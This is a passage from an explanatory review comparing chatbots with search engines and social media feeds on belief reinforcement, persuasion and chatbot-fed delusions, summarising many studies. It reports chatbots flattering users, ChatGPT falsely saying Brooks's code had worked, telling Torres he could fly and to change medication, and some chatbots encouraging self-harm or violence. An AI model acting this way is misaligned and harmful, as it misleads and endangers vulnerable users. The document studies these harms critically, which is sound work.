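Chatbots could also agree with users more in later conversations than in the first. Participants in these experiments mostly talked to a chatbot that had no information about them, whereas Jain and colleagues found that a stored profile of the user made several models more sycophantic.

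## What do direct comparisons of generated and selected information show?

Few studies directly compare a system that generates information with one that selects it, and most of those use a search engine rather than a feed. A search engine selects existing pages, as a recommender does, but only after the user has typed a question. Comparing it with a chatbot shows what changes when the reply is new text instead of a list of pages. These comparisons provide little evidence about feeds, which supply content that users haven't requested.

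### Do people ask chatbots more one-sided questions?

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research universal health care, student debt relief or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. Participants stated their position, entered at least three queries and wrote a short essay. Forty used a conventional search engine and 75 used a chatbot built on a 2023 version of GPT-4. About half of the chatbot users got links to its sources. For each topic, both systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

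The researchers scored each participant's queries as follows:

one-sidedness = % of queries favouring the participant's view − % going against it

The score is the percentage of a person's queries that were favourable minus the percentage that were unfavourable, so three favourable queries and two unfavourable ones score 20%. The average was 1.5% with the search engine, 15% with the plain chatbot and 16% with the chatbot that gave links. Chatbot users entered about three and a half queries each, so a score of 15% means they averaged roughly half a query more on the favourable side. The researchers suggest that people express opinions more freely in conversation. One participant, for example, complained to the chatbot about greedy colleges before getting to the question.

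Opinions did not shift with the queries. No group's average opinion moved by as much as 0.1 on a six-point scale, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. The groups did differ in how they judged two new articles, one for the participant's side and one against. Participants rated their agreement with each article and their trust in it on five-point scales. The gap in agreement between the two articles was 0.8 points among search users and 1.8 to 1.9 among chatbot users. The gap in trust was 0.35 points among search users and 0.8 to 0.9 among chatbot users. Sharma, Liao and Xiao treat this as polarization, but they did not measure either gap beforehand, and the result is hard to reconcile with opinions that barely changed.

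The query score also doesn't measure which results people chose to open, a choice only search users had to make. On average, they opened 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. With a search engine, some of a user's bias may therefore show up in the results they open instead of in their queries.

In a second experiment, 148 other people used a chatbot with a hidden slant. The researchers restricted the documents it could retrieve and instructed it to favour one side. The 75 chatbot users from the first experiment served as the neutral group.

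| Hidden slant | One-sidedness of queries | Shift towards starting view | One-sidedness of essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the participant's view | 43% | +0.27 | 52% |
| None | 16% | 0.00 | 35% |
| Against the participant's view | 12% | +0.08 | 16% |

Participants asked the agreeable chatbot more one-sided questions, which is a feedback loop within a single session. The effect on opinion was weaker. The average shift was 0.27 points, equivalent to about a quarter of people moving one point, and its difference from the neutral group fell just short of significance. The neutral group came from an earlier round of recruitment, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. Participants noticed when a chatbot was slanted against their views, but they did not rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. No participants used a slanted search engine, so a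 slanted list of links might have had the same effects.

### What happens when the question is slanted?

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people on how the wording of a query affects belief. In six of them, people were randomly assigned to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then gave their opinion. In another, 774 people read an answer that ChatGPT 3.5 had already given to one of the phrases. The table gives the difference in belief, in standard deviations, between people assigned to opposite phrases, for three topics tested with both Google and ChatGPT.

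| Topic | Google | ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

In his interview with Chicago Booth Review, Urminsky calls the results for search engines and AI "quite parallel". The effects run in the same direction but differ in size. The table can't be used to determine which system has the stronger effect, because the Google and ChatGPT studies had separately recruited participants, who ran a live search in the Google study and read a prepared answer in the ChatGPT study. ChatGPT's answers mentioned the opposing view, usually as a caveat at the end. Urminsky concludes that a closing caveat is not enough, because readers respond to the weight of what comes before it.

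A check on the Google results suggests that the content of the search results, rather than the search phrase, changed people's beliefs. The researchers told 251 people that they were seeing results for different phrases about caffeine but showed everyone the same balanced page. Beliefs did not differ between the groups given different phrases.

Researchers chose the slant in these experiments, so the effects are larger than an ordinary search would produce. When 768 people wrote their own queries, 9% to 34% of the queries leaned one way, depending on the topic. The correlation between people's beliefs and the direction of their queries was weak (0.13 to 0.24), but it rose to 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the query to confirm what they believed, so most of this bias was probably unintentional.

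One study followed the whole process on Google with 751 participants. Some searched for information on caffeine in their own words, and the rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". People who had started one point apart ended, on average, 0.64 points apart if they used their own words and 0.55 points apart if they used the balanced phrase. Reinforcement on both sides would have widened the gap to more than one point. Slanted queries therefore seem to have slowed people's convergence rather than driven them apart, although random variation in people's answers also lowers both figures.

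Leung and Urminsky then broadened the answers without telling participants. They tested a search engine and a chatbot on the same subject, how age affects thinking. With the search engine, 770 people saw results either for their own query or for a balanced mixture. With the chatbot, 793 people got a reply that either answered the query narrowly or covered several points of view. Broader answers made people's average view of ageing more positive, by 0.60 points with the search engine and 0.58 points with the chatbot. People found the broader answers just as useful and relevant.

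The near-identical figures suggest that breadth matters more than whether the system selects or generates the information. But the figures are only group averages, so a general shift towards optimism about old age would look the same as each person correcting for a slanted question. Leung and Urminsky also chose subjects on which people are fairly open to persuasion, and they expect broader answers to have less effect on divisive political subjects.

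### Do people check what a chatbot tells them?

Unlike a search engine, which shows several sources, a chatbot gives one answer. In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) studied what people do when that answer is wrong. They asked 50 people in India three questions and 64 people in Ireland four questions about which politicians from sexual and gender minorities had won office, and when. About half of each group used ChatGPT 3.5 to find the answers, and the rest used Google.

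ChatGPT users got 25 of 211 answers right (12%), while Google users got 131 of 195 (67%). The paper focuses mainly on how people interpreted the false answers. One man believed ChatGPT's claim that India's parliament had four openly LGBTQIA+ members, when it had none, because it fitted the growing acceptance he saw around him. Among the 23 participants interviewed, only 2 of the 11 ChatGPT users had checked their answers, compared with 10 of the 12 Google users.

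Jacob and colleagues conclude that chatbots can give people false information that suits their views and goes unchecked. There is little evidence that the information suited the interviewees' views. Just over half of them called themselves liberal, and a liberal might well welcome news of four such members of parliament. But on the first Indian question, 16 of ChatGPT's 22 wrong answers were that India had never elected such a person to a state legislature. One woman called what ChatGPT told her "a surprising revelation", which sounds more like forming a new belief than strengthening an old one. The researchers did not measure anyone's beliefs before the task.

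The difference in checking also comes partly from how the tools work. Google users described opening several sites because no single one settled the matter, so checking was part of finding an answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarizes a later experiment in which people who used ChatGPT to choose the best of several options visited fewer outside websites than people who used Google, but chose just as well. Checking less does little harm when the answers are good. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from 2022, so it is a poor guide to how often current models get such facts wrong.

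### Do later comparisons find the same?

The largest comparison of chatbots with search used somewhat newer models. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in Britain research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others searched the internet. Everyone rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four subjects before and after the research.

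In the trial, doing research made people better at telling true statements from false ones, and using a chatbot worked about as well as using search. On the statistical model's scale, doing research had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search changed that by 0.02. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.05 as negligible. But the plausible range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so the trial didn't rule out a modest difference.

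The trial is less informative about reinforcement. People who did research came to agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, whichever tool they used. The analysis doesn't separate people by their starting views, so reinforcement on both sides could have cancelled out in this overall shift. The measure labelled "extremism" counts people who changed sides by crossing the midpoint of the scale, so it would miss someone who went from mildly to strongly opposed to immigration.

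In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues compared default GPT-4o with versions told to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed. The trial had no search group, so it doesn't show how a sycophantic chatbot compares with a search engine.

*Search or Chat?* (2026) also found no difference between people who researched a debated topic with a search engine and those who used a chatbot, either in how far they expanded their arguments or in how critically they reflected on the subject. An exploratory analysis suggested that the strength of people's attitudes and their intellectual humility mattered more than the tool. Neither this experiment nor the British one repeated Sharma, Liao and Xiao's measure of one-sided queries, so they don't contradict that study's findings,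 but they make it less likely that such queries lead to large differences in belief after one session.

### Are chatbots more moderate than social media?

John Burn-Murdoch argued in a March 2026 Financial Times article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, that chatbots push people towards the centre. He had earlier used survey data to show that people who post on social media are disproportionately from the radical left and right. He then had chatbots discuss policy with simulated users. According to the news site Hvylya, the discussions covered 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and half of the simulated users had political profiles based on real respondents.

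GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered the conversations towards the centre-left, and Grok steered them towards the centre-right. All four moved hardliners on both sides towards the middle, even when they had information about the user's politics. The chatbots almost never endorsed conspiracy theories, such as a link between vaccines and autism. These theories are more common among people who post on social media than among the public.

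No human being changed their mind in this analysis, because none took part in the conversations. In an opinion piece for UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch explains that the simulated users were themselves language models, and that Burn-Murdoch calculated their final positions with a fixed formula:

new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Suppose 0 is far left and 100 is far right, and a chatbot gives the same answer, at 45, to two users, one at 5 and one at 95. The formula moves them to 13 and 85, so the gap between them falls from 90 to 72. If a more sycophantic chatbot answers the first user at 30 and the second at 70, they move to 10 and 90, and the gap still falls, to 80. Any user more extreme than the chatbot's answer becomes more moderate, because the formula assumes that people move towards what they read. Rosen-Birch adds that the study behind the 20% figure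 tested chatbots whose task was to persuade people, which ordinary chatbots don't usually try to do.

He also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which is unfair, since the analysis included chatbots that knew their users' views. The analysis establishes that chatbots' answers are more moderate than hardliners' opinions. It is less certain that they are more moderate than a social media feed, because the social media figures describe people who post, and a recommender selects which of their posts anyone sees.

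Experiments with real people are a reason to be cautious about the formula. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured opinions before and after 4,088 conversations with six language models. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican did not shrink, although it had shrunk in earlier "deliberative polls", in which members of the public discussed the same issues with each other. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

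When the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked people to compare AI and social media, they said AI made them doubt their beliefs less often. This is good evidence of how people experience the two, and it fits the idea that chatbots reinforce beliefs, but it has other possible explanations. For example, people may encounter fewer political arguments on chatbots. In the British survey by Luettgau and colleagues, taken just after the 2024 election, 36% had recently used social media for political information and only 9% had used chatbots. Doubt is also a poor measure of belief change, since an infuriating post can strengthen a belief, and a clear explanation can correct one, without raising any doubt. The second experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao also showed that people often fail to notice when a chatbot is slanted in their favour, so they can't reliably report its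 influence.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to a feed or a chatbot and then measured how their beliefs changed. Luettgau and colleagues describe field data on how chatbot use affects attitudes as "extremely sparse". A suitable experiment would recruit people with a range of views on one subject, such as the flu vaccine. For eight weeks, one group would spend ten minutes a day on the subject using a personalized video feed, and another would do so using a chatbot that retains information about them. A third group would use neither, to account for changes in the news and for people's tendency to give less extreme answers the second time.

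Everyone would rate their belief that the vaccine is unsafe from 0 to 100 at the start, each week, at the end and some months later. The researchers would also record how certain people were and whether they got vaccinated. To separate reinforcement from a general shift, they would score each person by the direction of their starting view:

reinforcement = final rating − first rating, for people who start above 50

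reinforcement = first rating − final rating, for people who start below 50

If the sceptical woman goes from 60 to 70 and her doctor from 10 to 5, they score +10 and +5. If the doctor instead goes from 10 to 20, he scores −10 and their average is zero, as it should be when both have moved up by 10 points.

Even if the feed and the chatbot had different effects, generation might not be the cause, because a chatbot also responds only when asked and usually replies in text. Four groups would separate the effect of generation from the effect of asking, if all four received the same format, such as short videos.

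| | Content arrives unasked | User asks a question |
|---|---|---|
| Existing items | Ordinary feed | Search that returns existing videos |
| New items | Feed that makes videos for the viewer | Chatbot that replies with new videos |

Comparing the two rows would give the effect of generation, and comparing the two columns would give the effect of asking.

The number of people required depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

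n = 15.7 × (1 − ρ²) / d²

people, where ρ is the correlation between first and final ratings. If ρ is 0.8, a difference of 0.1 requires about 570 people per group. A difference of 0.03, which is as large as most of the estimates from the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, requires about 6,300. Even these numbers are optimistic, because people assigned to the feed would sometimes ask a chatbot about vaccines anyway, which would make the groups more alike and the difference harder to detect.

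## Is content written for one person more persuasive?

If writing for one reader makes a message more persuasive, chatbots have an advantage over recommenders. Researchers have tested this by giving language models information about their readers and measuring how much the readers' opinions change.

These studies use "tailoring" or "personalization" for three different things:

- **Using personal data.** A model might write differently for a retired nurse than for a student, or for an anxious person than for a calm one.
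- **Using stated reasons.** If the woman who doubts the flu vaccine has explained that her cousin fell ill, the model can address the cousin's illness instead of the general case for or against the vaccine.
- **Adapting during a conversation.** Each reply responds to what she has just written, even if the model knew nothing about her at the start.

### Debates with GPT-4

The best-known result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans took part in 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition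 from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

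An 81.2% rise in odds would turn a 50% chance into a 64% chance. The 81.2% figure combines the effect of the personal data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

To isolate the effect of personal data, we compare GPT-4 with and without it. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data (1.812 divided by 1.219). Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but they corrected a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with a large benefit from personal data or none at all.

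### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model to argue for one of 707 political positions, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

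The study tested the first two kinds of tailoring. In the simplest version, the model received the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In more elaborate versions, the researchers also used nine facts about each person, such as age and party, to train the model or to choose its replies. Without personalization, the conversations moved people by 8.5 points. Personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

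Other changes usually had larger effects.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the argument | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
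| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 one | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, they used its predictions to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies, given the conversation so far. This method partly adapts to the individual, since the best reply can depend on what the person has said.

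The amount of information in a conversation was a better predictor of its effect. The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation between the versions tested, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. But claims explain only part of the benefit of choosing the best reply. In the open models, that method added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain.

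When models gave more information, it was often less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making many claims.

### Why do some studies find a larger benefit?

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reached a more alarming conclusion from seven smaller studies with 1,788 people in total. In one, 471 people compared iPhone adverts that GPT-3 had written for opposite personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. On three of the four traits tested, people tended to prefer the advert that matched their personality, and telling them how the researchers had produced the adverts made no significant difference.

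That design shows that matched messages are more persuasive than mismatched ones, but not whether they are more persuasive than generic messages written for everybody. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared all three types in appeals for donations. Mismatched messages consistently did worst, while matched messages beat generic ones in one study but not in the other. Some of the apparent benefit of tailoring may therefore come from mismatched messages being less persuasive than generic ones.

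People can also prefer an advert without it changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats how persuasive a message seems and how much it persuades people as separate outcomes, because earlier studies found that the two can differ.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, measured opinions before and after people read or discussed an argument. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each participant's view on immigration or on teaching about controversial subjects in schools. Some people read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their traits and beliefs. Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailoring made no clear difference.

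These experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would have missed a benefit of 0.43, and their results are compatible with those of the British study. Argyle and colleagues also used a language model to summarize the core of each argument, and found that the tailored and generic messages made largely the same case. Knowing more about a person can't help much if the best argument is much the same for most people.

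Defenders of tailoring reply that age and party are crude information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting and cites the view that personality and moral values would work better. This is possible, but the British study also gave the persuader people's own explanations of their opinions, which should be more useful than their age.

### Does the conversation itself persuade?

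The third kind of tailoring is the hardest to isolate. In the British study, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. But the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, could also contain more information than the message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation over a single message, possibly because their conversations lasted a few minutes at most.

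In a later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which people talked to models, ordinary members of the public, champion debaters or professional fundraisers. In one version, the researchers limited the model to writing as briefly and slowly as a debater, but left it free to respond to each person.

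| | Ordinary model | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Persuasive effect | About 14 points | About 10 points |

The restriction removed the model's advantage over debaters who had practised against it. Both versions of the model could adapt to the participant, so adaptation can't explain the four-point difference between them. The restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so the experiment doesn't show that the number of claims alone caused the difference. Humans also did no better when they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts.

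When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after these conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A chatbot's long-term influence may therefore depend on how often someone returns to the subject.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had neither. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent as the days passed. After the first conversation, both personalized groups were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing to follow its advice than the third group. The chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to use yet, so its instruction to personalize may itself have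 put people off. The study did not test whether people's existing beliefs grew stronger.

### Can these results tell us about reinforcement?

Most of these experiments measure persuasion, often by trying to change people's views rather than strengthen them. The 2025 British study assigned positions regardless of participants' views, so some heard arguments for their own side. The average effect was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. If those who disagreed made up half the sample, everyone else must have moved by about 3.6 points on average. Some of these others were undecided, so this is only a rough guide to how much supporting arguments strengthen a view someone already holds.

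The effect may be smaller because of the scale's upper limit, so it doesn't show that people resist arguments for their own side. Someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 10 points, however convincing the chatbot is. Asking people how certain they are, or what it would take to change their minds, could detect strengthening that the agreement scale misses.

Experiments in which a chatbot supports the user's existing view test reinforcement more directly. In the study by Rathje and colleagues, facts rather than validation appeared to make attitudes more extreme, so information seems to matter for reinforcement as well as persuasion. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* is less informative because it counted changes of opinion, which would miss someone who kept the same opinion but held it more firmly. Of its 83 participants, 59% changed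 their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 33% after one that agreed and 31% after a balanced one.

None of these tests compared a tailored agreeable chatbot with an untailored one. Tailoring could matter less for reinforcement, because a chatbot that agrees with the woman has no objections to overcome. Or it could matter more, because she already knows the general arguments against the vaccine, and a new explanation of her cousin's illness may be the only thing that adds to them.

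In the persuasion experiments, the researchers fixed the position and let the model tailor the argument for it. A sycophantic chatbot adapts the position itself to the user. People seem to welcome this. In an experiment with 1,000 participants, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found that people preferred, and placed more trust in, assistants that shared their opinions.

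Even if a chatbot strengthened the woman's belief, she might not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of models and types of conversation. The combinations that changed attitudes the most were not the ones that led the most people to act, for example by signing a petition. Providing information worked well for changing attitudes but not for getting people to act.

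### How much of the concern rests on tailoring?

In the best evidence available, tailoring a message to someone's personal data and stated reasons adds little to its persuasiveness. In the British study, a single message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, holding a conversation added 3.6, and personalization added an average of 0.43 across the models tested. By a rough calculation, the untailored message accounts for about 63% of the total, conversation for 33% and personalization for 4%.

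The concern about one-to-one content therefore rests more on dialogue than on the data the system has about the user. Dialogue's 33% may come partly from adapting to the person and partly from supplying more information. Researchers could separate the two by having some people read a transcript of someone else's conversation, which would contain as much information but not be adapted to the reader.

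For a common belief, a recommender's inability to write for one person may matter little, because a ready-made argument has most of the effect of one written for the individual. Dialogue's advantage over a feed is also uncertain, because the British study compared conversation with a 200-word text, whereas a feed can show the woman an hour of videos on the same subject, with as many claims as a long chat.

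## How do online radicalization and delusions fed by chatbots compare?

Most experiments so far measure averages, which may barely change even when a few people are seriously harmed. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often involving delusions, and mania is a period of abnormally high energy, little sleep and often grandiose ideas. At that rate, an experiment with 1,500 participants would include about one such person. Evidence on severe harm therefore comes mainly from case histories, medical records and chat logs, and, for recommenders, from inquests and court cases.

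### Two documented cases

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, first used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). In May 2025, he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that we live in a digital world run by a powerful computer. ChatGPT told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed inside false systems to wake people up. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* reports that it also suggested he abandon his friends and family and change his medication. According to the Times, he stopped taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine, took more ketamine and largely stopped seeing people. When he asked whether he could fly if he jumped off a 19-storey building, ChatGPT replied that he would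 not fall if he truly believed he could fly. He later accused it of lying, and it said that it had manipulated him and a dozen others. Torres believed this confession, but it was presumably made up too.

The Times, as quoted by Longreads (2025), wrote that Torres had no history of mental illness that might cause breaks with reality. The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected that the report shows ChatGPT feeding Torres's delusions but contains "zero evidence" that it caused them. He also noted that Torres was already taking prescribed medication. His objection about the cause is fair, but even a chatbot that didn't cause someone's delusions can do great harm by telling him to give up his medication and his friends.

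The case of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, is better documented because he gave the Times his whole transcript. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reprints the Times analysis. In May 2025, his son showed him a video about pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He said that current models of the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world.

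Over the next few days, ChatGPT said that their new mathematics could break the encryption that protects payments. It wrote real programs to test this, and when they had little success, it falsely said that they had worked. Brooks now believed he had to prevent a disaster. He sent warnings drafted by ChatGPT to security professionals and to agencies including the US National Security Agency. Hardly anyone answered, and ChatGPT told him that the silence showed how serious his findings were and that a security agency was probably watching him. He spent 300 hours on the conversation in 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day. He asked for a reality check over 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

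Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true at close to 0%. But when the Times gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts of his conversation with ChatGPT to continue, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. Although the test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, it suggests that Gemini helped Brooks mainly because its context did not include the three weeks of agreement.

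Professionals disagree about what happened to Brooks. A Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His own therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

### How many people are affected?

The Human Line Project, a support organization for people harmed by chatbot-fed delusions, had collected stories from 22 countries by March 2026. They included 15 suicides, 90 hospitalizations and six arrests, according to a Guardian article quoted by Irish Tech News. These counts can't be converted into a rate because they don't come from a defined population. People volunteered their stories, so the true number of cases could be much larger, and it's impossible to tell from a story alone what the chatbot contributed.

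OpenAI's estimate does have a denominator, its 800 million weekly users, and the 0.07% who show possible signs of psychosis or mania come to about 560,000 people. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, also quotes OpenAI's figure that 0.01% of messages contain such signs. Neither figure measures harm done by ChatGPT. Roughly 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder at any given time, so hundreds of thousands of users would probably show signs of one even if chatbots had no effect on them.

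After noticing more patients with delusions related to AI, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that such cases were rare overall. Dolan's *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (2026) reports that 61% of the cases found were in people having their first episode of psychosis. First-episode patients may be more vulnerable to chatbots, but clinicians may also question new patients more closely about what they did before falling ill. The search could find only cases in which someone had recorded a chatbot's involvement.

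### What do the conversations contain?

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message using a set of 28 codes, and its labels matched the researchers' on about 78% of a sample.

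Of the users' messages, 15.5% were labeled delusional. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it implied it was sentient. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as they otherwise would have. The chatbot may have been holding people's attention, but people who have fallen in love with it would talk to it for longer anyway.

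The chatbot responded inconsistently to danger. The researchers confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. It did worse with 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence in only 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% in one passage and 33% elsewhere.

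Moore and colleagues had no comparison group and left out logs that showed no delusions, so their percentages describe only logs with delusions. They report sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbot's messages (more than 80% in another passage), but their count includes summaries of what the user has just said, which chatbots presumably also give in many harmless conversations.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead looked for rare problems in ordinary use. Their study, led by Anthropic researchers, used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. The category covers replies that confirm delusional beliefs or contain fabricated information. In 0.048%, or about 720 conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted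 belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. These are percentages of conversations, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's percentage of users.

When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it usually did so by validating what the user already believed. Outright fabrication was rare. In most of the patterns the researchers identified, the distortion grew during the conversation as users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. In the experiment by Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, validation without facts did not make political attitudes more extreme. The difference may be that someone who asks whether her colleagues are spying on her has no published facts to consult. If the chatbot replies "CONFIRMED", as Claude did in some of these conversations, she may treat the reply itself as evidence.

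Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings without other safeguards would reward it for having such conversations.

### How might the loop work?

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2025) proposes that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The chatbot's agreement strengthens the user's suspicion, and the user's next messages then make the chatbot's replies more suspicious. People with psychosis are likely to be more susceptible because they tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. People who are isolated or socially anxious are also likely to be more susceptible, because they have fewer friends to contradict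 the chatbot and more reason to keep talking to it.

The researchers tested this with 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o mini played a worker, with varying degrees of paranoia, whose team had not invited him to lunch. Another played the chatbot, in one of six styles from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. The worker's rating predicted the rating of the chatbot's next message with a coefficient of 0.450, and the chatbot's rating predicted that of the worker's next message with one of 0.374.

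Multiplying the two gives about 0.17, so an extra point of paranoia from the worker would return to him as roughly a sixth of a point. The effect would fade on its own, as in the lock-in model when the round trip multiplies confidence by less than one. Lasting escalation would require another factor, such as a user whose suspicion persists once it has risen. The simulation also included no people, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to be paranoid. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

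People often call a chatbot's false statements hallucinations. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; journal version 2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that users can also hallucinate with a chatbot, when the two build up a false belief together. She starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can take place partly in tools outside the head, such as a notebook that someone relies on to remember. A chatbot can store a false belief as a notebook does, but it also answers like a companion, so it can elaborate the belief and give the user the sense that somebody else shares it. On this view, neither Brooks nor ChatGPT would have arrived at his delusion alone. He contributed the vague idea about time and numbers, and ChatGPT contributed the formulas and the spy story.

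Both accounts describe the process well but don't explain why so few users go through it. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) also objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*, because in the classic cases a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone else, and a chatbot isn't psychotic. It adds that nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases were suffering from.

### Do newer models validate delusions less?

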